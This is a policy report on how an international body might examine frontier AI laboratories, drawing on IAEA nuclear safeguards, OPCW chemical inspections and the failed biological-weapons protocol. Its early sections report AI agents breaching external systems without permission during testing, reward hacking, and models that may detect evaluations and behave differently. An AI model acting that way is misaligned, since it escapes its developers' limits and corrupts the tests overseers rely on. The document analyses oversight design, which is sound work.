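# International bodies that could examine AI laboratories: precedents and feasibility for evaluating training runs and reporting incidents across borders

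## What international oversight of AI laboratories exists, and what is missing?

International oversight of AI laboratories would mean that a body answerable to many governments can find out what the companies building the most capable AI systems are doing and check their claims. As of early December 2026, very little such oversight exists. A United Nations panel of scientists reviews research, governments meet once a year for UN-hosted talks, and agencies in a few countries test models that companies agree to submit. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, identified the gaps in a July 2026 article for PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, no arrangement exists for evaluating training runs (the long computations that produce AI models), and countries share no infrastructure for reporting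 AI incidents to one another.

Accascina argues that the UN has treated AI as something that arrives from elsewhere. Its compacts, ethics recommendations and summits address what he calls the demand side, meaning how countries receive and use the technology. He sees no meaningful UN presence on the supply side, where companies build, evaluate and release models, which leaves oversight there to national governments and the companies themselves. In June 2026, for example, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability*. About two weeks in, by Accascina's account, Washington authorised release to roughly a hundred American institutions,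 and users elsewhere had no say in either decision.

His list needs qualifying. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are technical examiners that test frontier models under voluntary agreements, but each works for one government. The European Union's AI Act applies across 27 countries, but it binds developers only for the European market. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted in July that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases, and that providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. The databases help people study past cases, but they do not oblige a government that learns of an accident in one of its laboratories to warn another government whose systems the accident may have reached.

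### How a laboratory makes and releases a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights start at arbitrary values. During pre-training, the developer's computers feed the model text, images and code, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After a very large number of repetitions, the model can write, program and answer questions. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, a person or a scoring program grades each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high grade. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to get a high grade without doing the task. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's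 brief of September 2026, treats reward hacking as one way in which training can go wrong and leave a model with goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

The training run is the computation that does all this. It lasts from days to months, and engineers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. During the run they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a model that an examiner could load and test before the run ends.

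Companies then evaluate the model with structured tests of what it can do, tends to do, or can be made to do by a determined user. As the Panel pointed out, the company compares the results with risk thresholds it wrote itself, without standard tests or outside verification. It then decides whether to release the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can watch for misuse and cut users off, though the Panel rates its ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient". If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, and the Panel rates that ability as "almost none".

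Much of the risk arises before release. In 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own using software tools) from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external computer systems without permission. Biometric Update observed that all of these incidents occurred during testing. An oversight body whose authority began at release would have had no right to examine them as they happened.

### What the United Nations has

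The General Assembly created the UN's two instruments, the Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The idea came from an advisory body to the Secretary-General, which had asked a year earlier for a group of scientists modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024).

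The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. Their three-year terms end in February 2029. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. The United States and China, which host most frontier laboratories, have two members each. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

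The members' task is to write one report a year "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter thematic briefs when they see fit. The General Assembly confined the work to the non-military domain. It asked the Secretary-General to find secretariat support within existing resources and encouraged states, foundations and companies to contribute voluntarily, on condition that the UN publishes the contributions. The secretariat that supports the members draws on the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The resolution does not provide for examiners, laboratory staff or computers on which to run a model.

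The Panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, describes limits on outside scrutiny that seem to apply to the Panel itself. The Panel wrote that developers keep inside knowledge of their systems to themselves, that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also wrote that the tests are getting weaker, because models can memorise published answers, many now score almost perfectly on tests meant to tell them apart, and some may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. One promising check uses a second program, trained to read a model's internal activity and predict, for instance, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can run that check on a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access than they usually get, and the Panel has no means of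 granting or using such access.

The Panel found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it. The Panel also cited a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

The September brief was the Panel's first on a single event. Agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief defines loss of control of an autonomous AI system as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer it, hold it within limits or shut it down. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said people could lose control of a system if its goal conflicts with their intentions, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings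 do not stop it. All three conditions were present in a real system that summer. The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. It observed in the brief that AI failures can cross national borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for filling Accascina's third gap, although the Panel cannot fill it itself.

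The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society that lasts up to two days. The first session is in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is in New York in May 2027. Two co-chairs summarize each session, and before the second they must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the May session. According to the FAQ, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue regulates or enforces anything. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both in its 2027 review of the UN's digital compact.

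### What the Panel can demand from a company

The resolution gives the Panel no power to require documents, interview staff, enter premises or test a model. Its one provision for contact with outside specialists lets the Panel "consult informally with external experts", who are free to decline. When the September brief came out, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage further with the Panel, dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

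For its brief, the Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, on wider research, and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI had engaged METR for a review that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, would be short and limited to a specific set of questions, without a full search for root causes. The brief may well be right on every point, but if both companies had kept quiet, the Panel would have had no way of discovering the incident.

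The comparison with the IPCC, which the Panel's founders intended and AFP drew in *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), is weaker here. The IPCC assesses published work and does no research of its own. That suffices because weather services, satellite agencies and universities publish the measurements, and they can measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere without access to power stations. The corresponding evidence about a frontier model (its checkpoints, its internal test results, the logs of what its agents did) is stored on one company's computers. The same method applied to AI can therefore assess only what companies and their invited reviewers have released.

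In other respects the Panel has advantages over its model, the IPCC. Its findings need no approval from the UN, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. It is also much faster, and published the brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, while an IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. The nations at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety commissioned a separate series of assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), the latest in the series, had more than 100 expert contributors and is also a synthesis of existing evidence.

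### Four functions that proposals merge

Calls for an international AI agency tend to combine several jobs in one institution. In September 2026, for instance, 22 leaders signed a joint call for states to explore a body that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Assessing science, setting standards, examining facilities and exchanging incident reports require very different powers, and a state might accept one while refusing another.

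Assessing science, as the IPCC does, has the fewest requirements. Experts need time, independence and material to review. No company or state has to give anything up, which is probably why this is the one function the UN already performs for AI.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency whose technical specifications let telephone and data networks connect across borders, is the obvious example of a standards body. Such a body must be able to get engineers and governments to adopt a text, which gains force when national laws or large buyers require it. The ITU has already started work on AI agents. Its security group went from eight work items on the subject to 25 in a year, Biometric Update reported, and in July 2026 it launched a group on trust and identity with the backing of 54 governments. Such standards can specify how an agent proves its identity or what records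 it must leave. For training runs, a standard could specify which evaluations a developer performs at which checkpoints, so that results from different laboratories are comparable, but it could not verify that the developer had performed them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examines nuclear material by sending inspectors into the plants. An examining body needs the host state's formal legal consent, a right of entry at agreed notice, access to records, and staff skilled enough to tell whether a declaration matches what they find. Accascina cites the IAEA as his precedent but proposes something a good deal weaker. He suggests a small standing evaluation unit, assembled from assets such as the UN's International Computing Centre, with laboratories invited to extend to it the voluntary agreements they already honour with the British and American governments. IAEA inspectors enter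 under agreements that bind the state, whereas this unit would test only what companies chose to submit and learn about a training run only what they chose to tell it, so it would not close the gap on training runs. It still has some merit as a first step, because it would need no treaty and would give the other 191 UN members evaluation results from a source that answers to them.

The World Health Organization shows how the exchange of incident reports can work. Under the International Health Regulations, each government designates an office that must notify the organisation of disease outbreaks that could spread internationally. A similar system for AI would need a duty on governments to notify, national laws obliging companies to tell their own government first, rules on confidentiality, and staff on call to read the reports. It may be the easiest of the missing functions to start with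 because it would not need a right to enter laboratories. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, took roughly this view when he proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September 2026. He pointed to the ITU for standards and the IAEA for verification, as separate jobs. Because countries do not trust one another, he wanted to begin with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and on cross-border incident reporting.

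Having one body both examine laboratories and collect incident reports creates another problem. A company will report its own mistakes more readily to an office that cannot use the report to delay its next model, but an examiner's findings are of little use unless they lead to action. International aviation rules separate accident investigation from the assignment of blame for much the same reason.

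## How do nuclear inspectors get into a facility, and what can they establish?

IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant only if the host state has signed an agreement with the agency. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires such an agreement from every member without nuclear weapons. These agreements follow the model in INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, which means the agency can check that none is diverted to weapons. The state keeps accounts of the material, and the agency checks them against its own measurements.

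The United States and China are two of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not require them to accept inspections. Both have voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors. The two countries that host most frontier AI laboratories have therefore never been subject to the full inspection system that proposals for an AI inspectorate use as their model.

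### Who the inspectors are and where they may go

The agency's director general sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. INFCIRC/153 does not require the state to give reasons for a refusal. The state can later object to an inspector it has accepted, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors.

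Most states accept the IAEA's proposed inspectors without replying, according to the agency's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014). But a state can use its right of refusal to remove the inspectors who know its plants best. Iran has removed experienced inspectors this way, which director general Rafael Grossi listed among the obstacles to verification in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

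Once inside, inspectors on a routine inspection may visit only certain "strategic points", which the agency and the state negotiate for each plant. They may also read the accounting and operating records, but they may not run any equipment or give orders to staff. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay their work.

The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week for most others. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice. At some plants, inspectors hand their notification to the operator at the gate, according to the 2014 guide. Several states had to change their laws to make this workable, because those laws required an official to be present at every inspection.

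INFCIRC/153 also caps the time inspectors can spend. A reactor can receive up to 50 inspector-days a year on average. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit in days is 30 times the square root of its stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. This limit is never less than 450 days. A plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg could receive about 2,700 inspector-days, or nine inspectors working full time.

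### What the accounts can show

Before nuclear material enters a new plant, the state has to send the agency design information, which covers the layout, the capacity, the route the material takes and the operator's methods for measuring it. Inspectors then compare the drawings with the building. They may photograph the moulds before builders pour the concrete, because the finished walls will hide pipes and openings. If the state regards a drawing as particularly sensitive, inspectors study it on site and the agency takes no copy. Inspectors usually compare the plant with its drawings again every year, partly to find out whether anyone has altered it so that it could make undeclared material.

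From the design, the agency divides the plant into areas and chooses the points at which the operator must measure everything that enters or leaves. The account for each area comes down to one subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 460 kg at stocktaking. It should have 500 kg, so 40 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, so enough for about five bombs appears to be missing.

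The 40 kg of unaccounted material could be the result of measurement error rather than theft. If the plant's measurements are wrong by 1 per cent, the uncertainty on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If that 80 kg is one standard deviation and the agency tolerates a false alarm one year in twenty, a thief would have to take about 260 kg before the agency had a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Good operators do better than 1 per cent on some measurements, but the uncertainty still grows with the size of the plant. For this reason, INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy beside every figure for unaccounted material.

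More frequent stocktaking helps detect sudden losses but can miss gradual ones. In an average month the plant handles 667 kg, with an uncertainty of just under 7 kg, so a sudden loss of 25 kg would be noticeable. A thief who took 2 kg a month would stay within the uncertainty each time and have 24 kg by the end of the year. If the scales always read slightly high, that error also adds up from month to month.

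### Seals, cameras and samples

Seals and cameras fill part of this gap because they do not depend on how accurately anyone can weigh plutonium. After inspectors measure a container's contents, they close it with a seal that shows tampering. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. A camera above a storage pond records whether anyone has moved a cask, whatever is in it. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

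The record is easy to interrupt. The guide describes a case in which a crane blocked a camera's view while workers were enlarging a store for spent reactor fuel. Inspectors had to compare the building's dimensions with the drawings to confirm that no one had created a new way to take the fuel out.

During an inspection, inspectors compare the plant's ledger with the state's reports, sort the items into groups and draw a random sample from each group to count, weigh and measure. They can use gamma and neutron detectors to identify material inside a closed container. When they need a laboratory analysis, the operator's employees take the sample while the inspectors watch. The samples go to the agency's laboratories near Vienna or to a network of approved laboratories in member states.

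Fuel factories receive and ship material too often for inspectors to attend every transfer, so the agency inspects them at random and at short notice. The operator sends a declaration, usually every day, to a secure electronic mailbox and keeps the declared material on site for an agreed period, normally one to three working days. Time stamps and digital signatures make the declaration hard to alter afterwards. Because the operator does not know when inspectors will arrive, a false entry on any day risks detection.

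Environmental sampling can also find traces of undeclared activities. An inspector wipes a surface, and a laboratory examines the swipe for nuclear particles, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains. Enrichment and plutonium separation shed particles that are very difficult to remove completely, and the particles' composition can indicate what kind of work took place.

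### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

For its first two decades, the inspection system was much better at checking declared material than at looking for anything else. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly verified its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre without finding any diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors could not routinely enter.

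Under INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may request a special inspection if it considers a state's information and explanations inadequate. Such an inspection can cover places that routine inspections do not. In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for access to two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but laboratory analysis of samples suggested it had done so several times.

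North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency could not force entry, because a special inspection gives access to extra places only "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the dispute goes to the board, which can call on the state to act without delay and can report it to the Security Council. The board reported North Korea in April. The country suspended its withdrawal that June, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was wrong, but they never got the access they needed to correct it.

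The IAEA later cited North Korea as one of the cases that showed it had to look for undeclared material and activities. It could take some measures under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (2010), a history from the US national laboratories, covers the preparations from 1991 to 1996 in its first volume. The board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Each state then had to decide whether to accept it.

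The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, or INFCIRC/540, widens what a state must declare. The list includes:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where it uses no nuclear material;
- the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site, with a map;
- the manufacture and export of specialised equipment;
- uranium mines, and plans for the next ten years.

The state has 180 days to make most of these declarations and must update them every May. It must also report exports of specialised equipment every quarter. A state that wants a hidden enrichment plant now has to conceal its suppliers and research as well as the plant. The agency can also compare one country's declared exports with another's declared imports.

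The protocol also creates "complementary access", which inspectors use to look for undeclared activity or to resolve a question about a declaration. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) gives the notice period as at least 24 hours in most cases. Inspectors already on a site for another purpose need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They can ask to see any place on a nuclear site. Elsewhere they can ask to take environmental samples at a location they choose, although a state that cannot let them in may offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer the question.

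The agency still cannot search a country at will. The protocol forbids it to verify the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". When a question arises, the agency must normally let the state explain before requesting access, and it must give its reasons for the request in writing. A state can also insist on managed access, which limits what inspectors see, to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a weapon, but the limits must still allow inspectors to answer their question. The protocol does make it harder for states to obstruct the appointment of inspectors, because a state that does not object to a person within three months is considered to have accepted them.

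In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. Signing the protocol is not enough for the broader conclusion, because the agency must first use the access it provides and resolve its questions.

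### Iran since June 2025

Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iranian facilities almost daily. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

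The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. On 30 July 2025 it wrote to Iran that verification of the country's declared stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, and inspectors regained access to almost all the undamaged facilities covered by Grossi's IAEA statement of November 2025. Iran did not supply the required report on the bombed facilities. Another war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities.

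On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to The Straits Times's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The resolution was based on a finding about the old uranium traces, made before inspectors lost access. It also cited the board's June 2026 demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Russia and China can veto sanctions, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

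According to Grossi's next report, of 13 November, inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material were unknown, The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. If Iran enriched the 440.9 kg further, it would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant twice in three months but could learn nothing about the status of Iran's other declared facilities. One of those, an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, has never been inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). At the board's meeting six days after Grossi's report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling",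 Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" in Iran, where inspectors could not get in to check. This is not a finding of diversion, which would require evidence that material had gone somewhere it should not have, such as a shortfall well beyond measurement error or declared uranium found in an undeclared plant. The uranium may still be where it was before the strikes, and the agency has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

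INFCIRC/153 lets the board act when inspectors cannot verify compliance, after giving the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. Without that rule, a state could avoid an adverse finding simply by keeping inspectors out. The board therefore has to weigh a refusal without treating it as proof of a weapons programme, though governments that already suspect such a programme may treat it as proof.

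Iran denies any non-compliance and blames the loss of access on the attacks. It also argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to strike, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. The Business Times noted that military action had followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. This gives a government reason to fear how others will use an inspector's report, even though it does not show that the findings caused the attacks. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied by promising to protect confidential information. Data centres are large and easy to locate, so a government that expected an attack might object to AI inspectors for similar reasons.

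### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure could work for AI. A host state could describe a large data centre before it opened, keep a national register of training runs, and agree a list of examiners while retaining the right to refuse individuals. It could also negotiate in advance which rooms, records and computers they might examine. The mailbox scheme is especially promising because examiners would not have to be present throughout a run that lasts for months. A laboratory could send in a daily record of its training runs and keep recent checkpoints for a few days, so that examiners could test a random sample of the checkpoints.

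Material accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights by copying. A sufficiently precise stocktaking would reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, because the plant would have 8 kg less. But a laboratory still has the original after someone copies a model, so even a perfectly precise stocktaking would find nothing missing.

Seals and cameras lose much of their value because model weights can leave through a network cable while the cabinet of computers stays sealed. Logs of network traffic might reveal the copying if the laboratory keeps them and the thief has not altered them. Swipe samples would not help, because copying leaves no particles. Inspectors may also have less time to detect a theft. The agency's goal of detecting diverted highly enriched uranium within one month makes sense because a state needs time to turn the material into a weapon, but someone who copies a model can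 use it as soon as they have enough computers to run it.

The chips that train models are more like nuclear material. They are physical, expensive and countable, and an inspector could compare a site's computing capacity with the training runs it declares. Small errors matter here too. A site with 100,000 chips, each averaging 400 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. An unexplained 1 per cent is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence alongside accounts of computing power, just as they do with accounts of plutonium. They would also learn little from these accounts about a stolen model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

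Identification is also harder for AI. A laboratory can identify a sample as uranium and measure its enrichment, and other laboratories would get the same result. An AI examiner who has found the right checkpoint still has to discover what the model can do, and a weak test may miss a dangerous ability.

A gap in access may be harder to make up for at an AI laboratory than at a nuclear site. If inspectors return to the bombed sites in Iran and find all 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, they can establish that none of that stock is in a bomb. Examiners who returned to an AI laboratory after a similar absence might find every checkpoint in place and still be unable to determine how many copies existed elsewhere.

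## Why do chemical plants have international inspectors and biology laboratories none?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected industrial sites in more than 80 countries since 1997. No international body inspects laboratories that grow anthrax. Treaties ban both chemical and biological weapons, but the Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspectorate and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, did not.

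Part of the reason is physical. A military stock of nerve agent requires tonnes of identifiable chemicals and equipment that can withstand them, but a vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within weeks, in the same tanks that a vaccine maker uses. The rest is political. Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections of biological facilities, and in 2001 the United States rejected the resulting draft.

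### How the OPCW inspects industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. The more lawful uses a chemical has, the more of it a site can make before the government has to declare the site.

| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Longest routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 g, with no minimum for work on protection against chemical weapons | Every declared site | No fixed limit |
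| Schedule 2: some lawful uses, small commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol (mustard gas, inks) | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: many lawful uses, large commercial quantities | Phosgene (plastics) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 24 hours |

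Inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, according to *Thresholds* by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Governments must impose these duties on companies through national law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act, for instance, also covers universities, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Each government sends the OPCW its declarations for the previous year by 31 March. For 2025, 66 states had something to declare, according to the OPCW (2026).

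The OPCW then chooses which sites to inspect, giving 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and 120 hours for Schedule 3 and other plants. Inspectors check whether the records and equipment match the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. By August 2025 they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections, or about 170 a year, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

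Inspectors rarely visit most plants. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that in 2000 the OPCW planned to inspect 25 of 35 Schedule 1 sites, 34 of 429 Schedule 3 sites, and six of about 5,500 other plants, which it was just starting to inspect. The treaty also limits each country's yearly inspections at Schedule 3 and other plants to three plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive eight a year.

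Inspectors usually analyse industrial samples on site. Their software can compare a result with the OPCW's library of relevant chemicals and display only the matches, so they can rule out a nerve agent without learning the company's recipe. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* has a confidentiality annex that requires staff to sign secrecy agreements and the OPCW to classify the sensitive information it receives. Under the annex, a commission settles disputes over leaks.

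If a sample has to leave the site, inspectors split it and send the parts to at least two outside laboratories, all of which must be designated by the OPCW. The inspected state may keep a portion for its own analysis. Designated laboratories have to keep passing proficiency tests by identifying chemicals that the organisers have hidden in a sample. In most cases a laboratory must take a test at least once a year, and its last three scores must be three As, or two As and a B.

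The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. The United States, China and Russia had two each, and Iran had one. Four of the 29 were suspended and could not receive real samples. Because rival powers belong to the same network and take the same tests, a government has less reason to dismiss a result as another country's fabrication. Russia has still disputed OPCW findings.

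### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover declared sites. If a member suspects a secret one, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

Inspectors may give as little as 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The state can dispute the boundary of the site but must provide access within 108 hours of their arrival. Under managed access, which states can also use in nuclear inspections, it can then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying with the treaty.

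No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025. A state that requests one takes several risks. Evidence may disappear during the four and a half days before inspectors get access, and the accused state can then present the fruitless inspection as proof of innocence. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to direct inspectors to the right building. It also invites a request to inspect its own sites. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never asked for an inspection.

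Syria would have been an obvious case for a challenge inspection. It joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemical agents, but the OPCW could never verify that its declaration was complete. The organisation later documented repeated chemical attacks in Syria and identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some of them. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection would have tested the procedure, but it might not have established much, because OPCW teams were already working on Syria's declaration and the Syrian government kept trying to mislead them.

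### The inspections that biology nearly had

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many reports are patchy or missing. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. In 1994 the members set up a group to negotiate a stronger, legally binding system. It began work in 1995, and by 2001 its Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise. The protocol would have introduced:

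- compulsory declarations of the most relevant sites, such as larger biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some production plants;
- up to seven randomly selected visits a year to any one country, each with at most four visitors and lasting no more than two days;
- visits to settle questions about a declaration;
- investigations of suspicious facilities and disease outbreaks.

More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July 2001, the US negotiator Donald Mahley announced that his government would not accept it, even with changes. His reasons appear in International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

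Mahley's main objection was that inspectors would find very little. The ingredients of nerve agents are toxic and corrosive, so relatively few plants make them, and those plants are easy to recognise. An undeclared one is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biology site could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of potentially relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. The protocol would have covered only some of these, and inspectors would have visited only a sample of those, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

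He also thought that visits could harm honest companies. A visitor might infer the size of a company's market from a plant's capacity, or learn from the layout of its equipment how it kept costs down. If the company covered the equipment, rivals could accuse it of hiding something. Similarly, declaring biodefence programmes in full might expose how the United States protected itself, but exempting them would let cheats hide violations there.

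Pearson and colleagues, who supported the protocol, replied that it had never aimed to list every capable site. National surveys suggested that Canada would have to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. The United States, which complained that the declarations would be incomplete, had itself argued for fewer biodefence declarations. Governments had also held trial visits at vaccine plants, drug companies and two biodefence sites, from which Pearson and colleagues concluded that the risk to secrets was minimal. In September 2000 Mahley himself had told Congress that chemical inspections at US military and commercial sites had not sacrificed sensitive information, and he had expected to achieve equal protection for biology.

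The supporters had the better argument about secrets because they could cite actual visits, but their case on detection was weaker. They assumed that 3.6 per cent of about 2,500 declared sites worldwide would receive a random visit each year, so a site could expect one visit in about 28 years. Pearson and colleagues answered that the aim was to build confidence rather than catch cheats, and that a government using a declared site for weapons work could never be certain of escaping notice. But the government could do the work in an undeclared laboratory instead. Another state would then have to request an investigation, and no state has yet been willing to do that under the chemical treaty.

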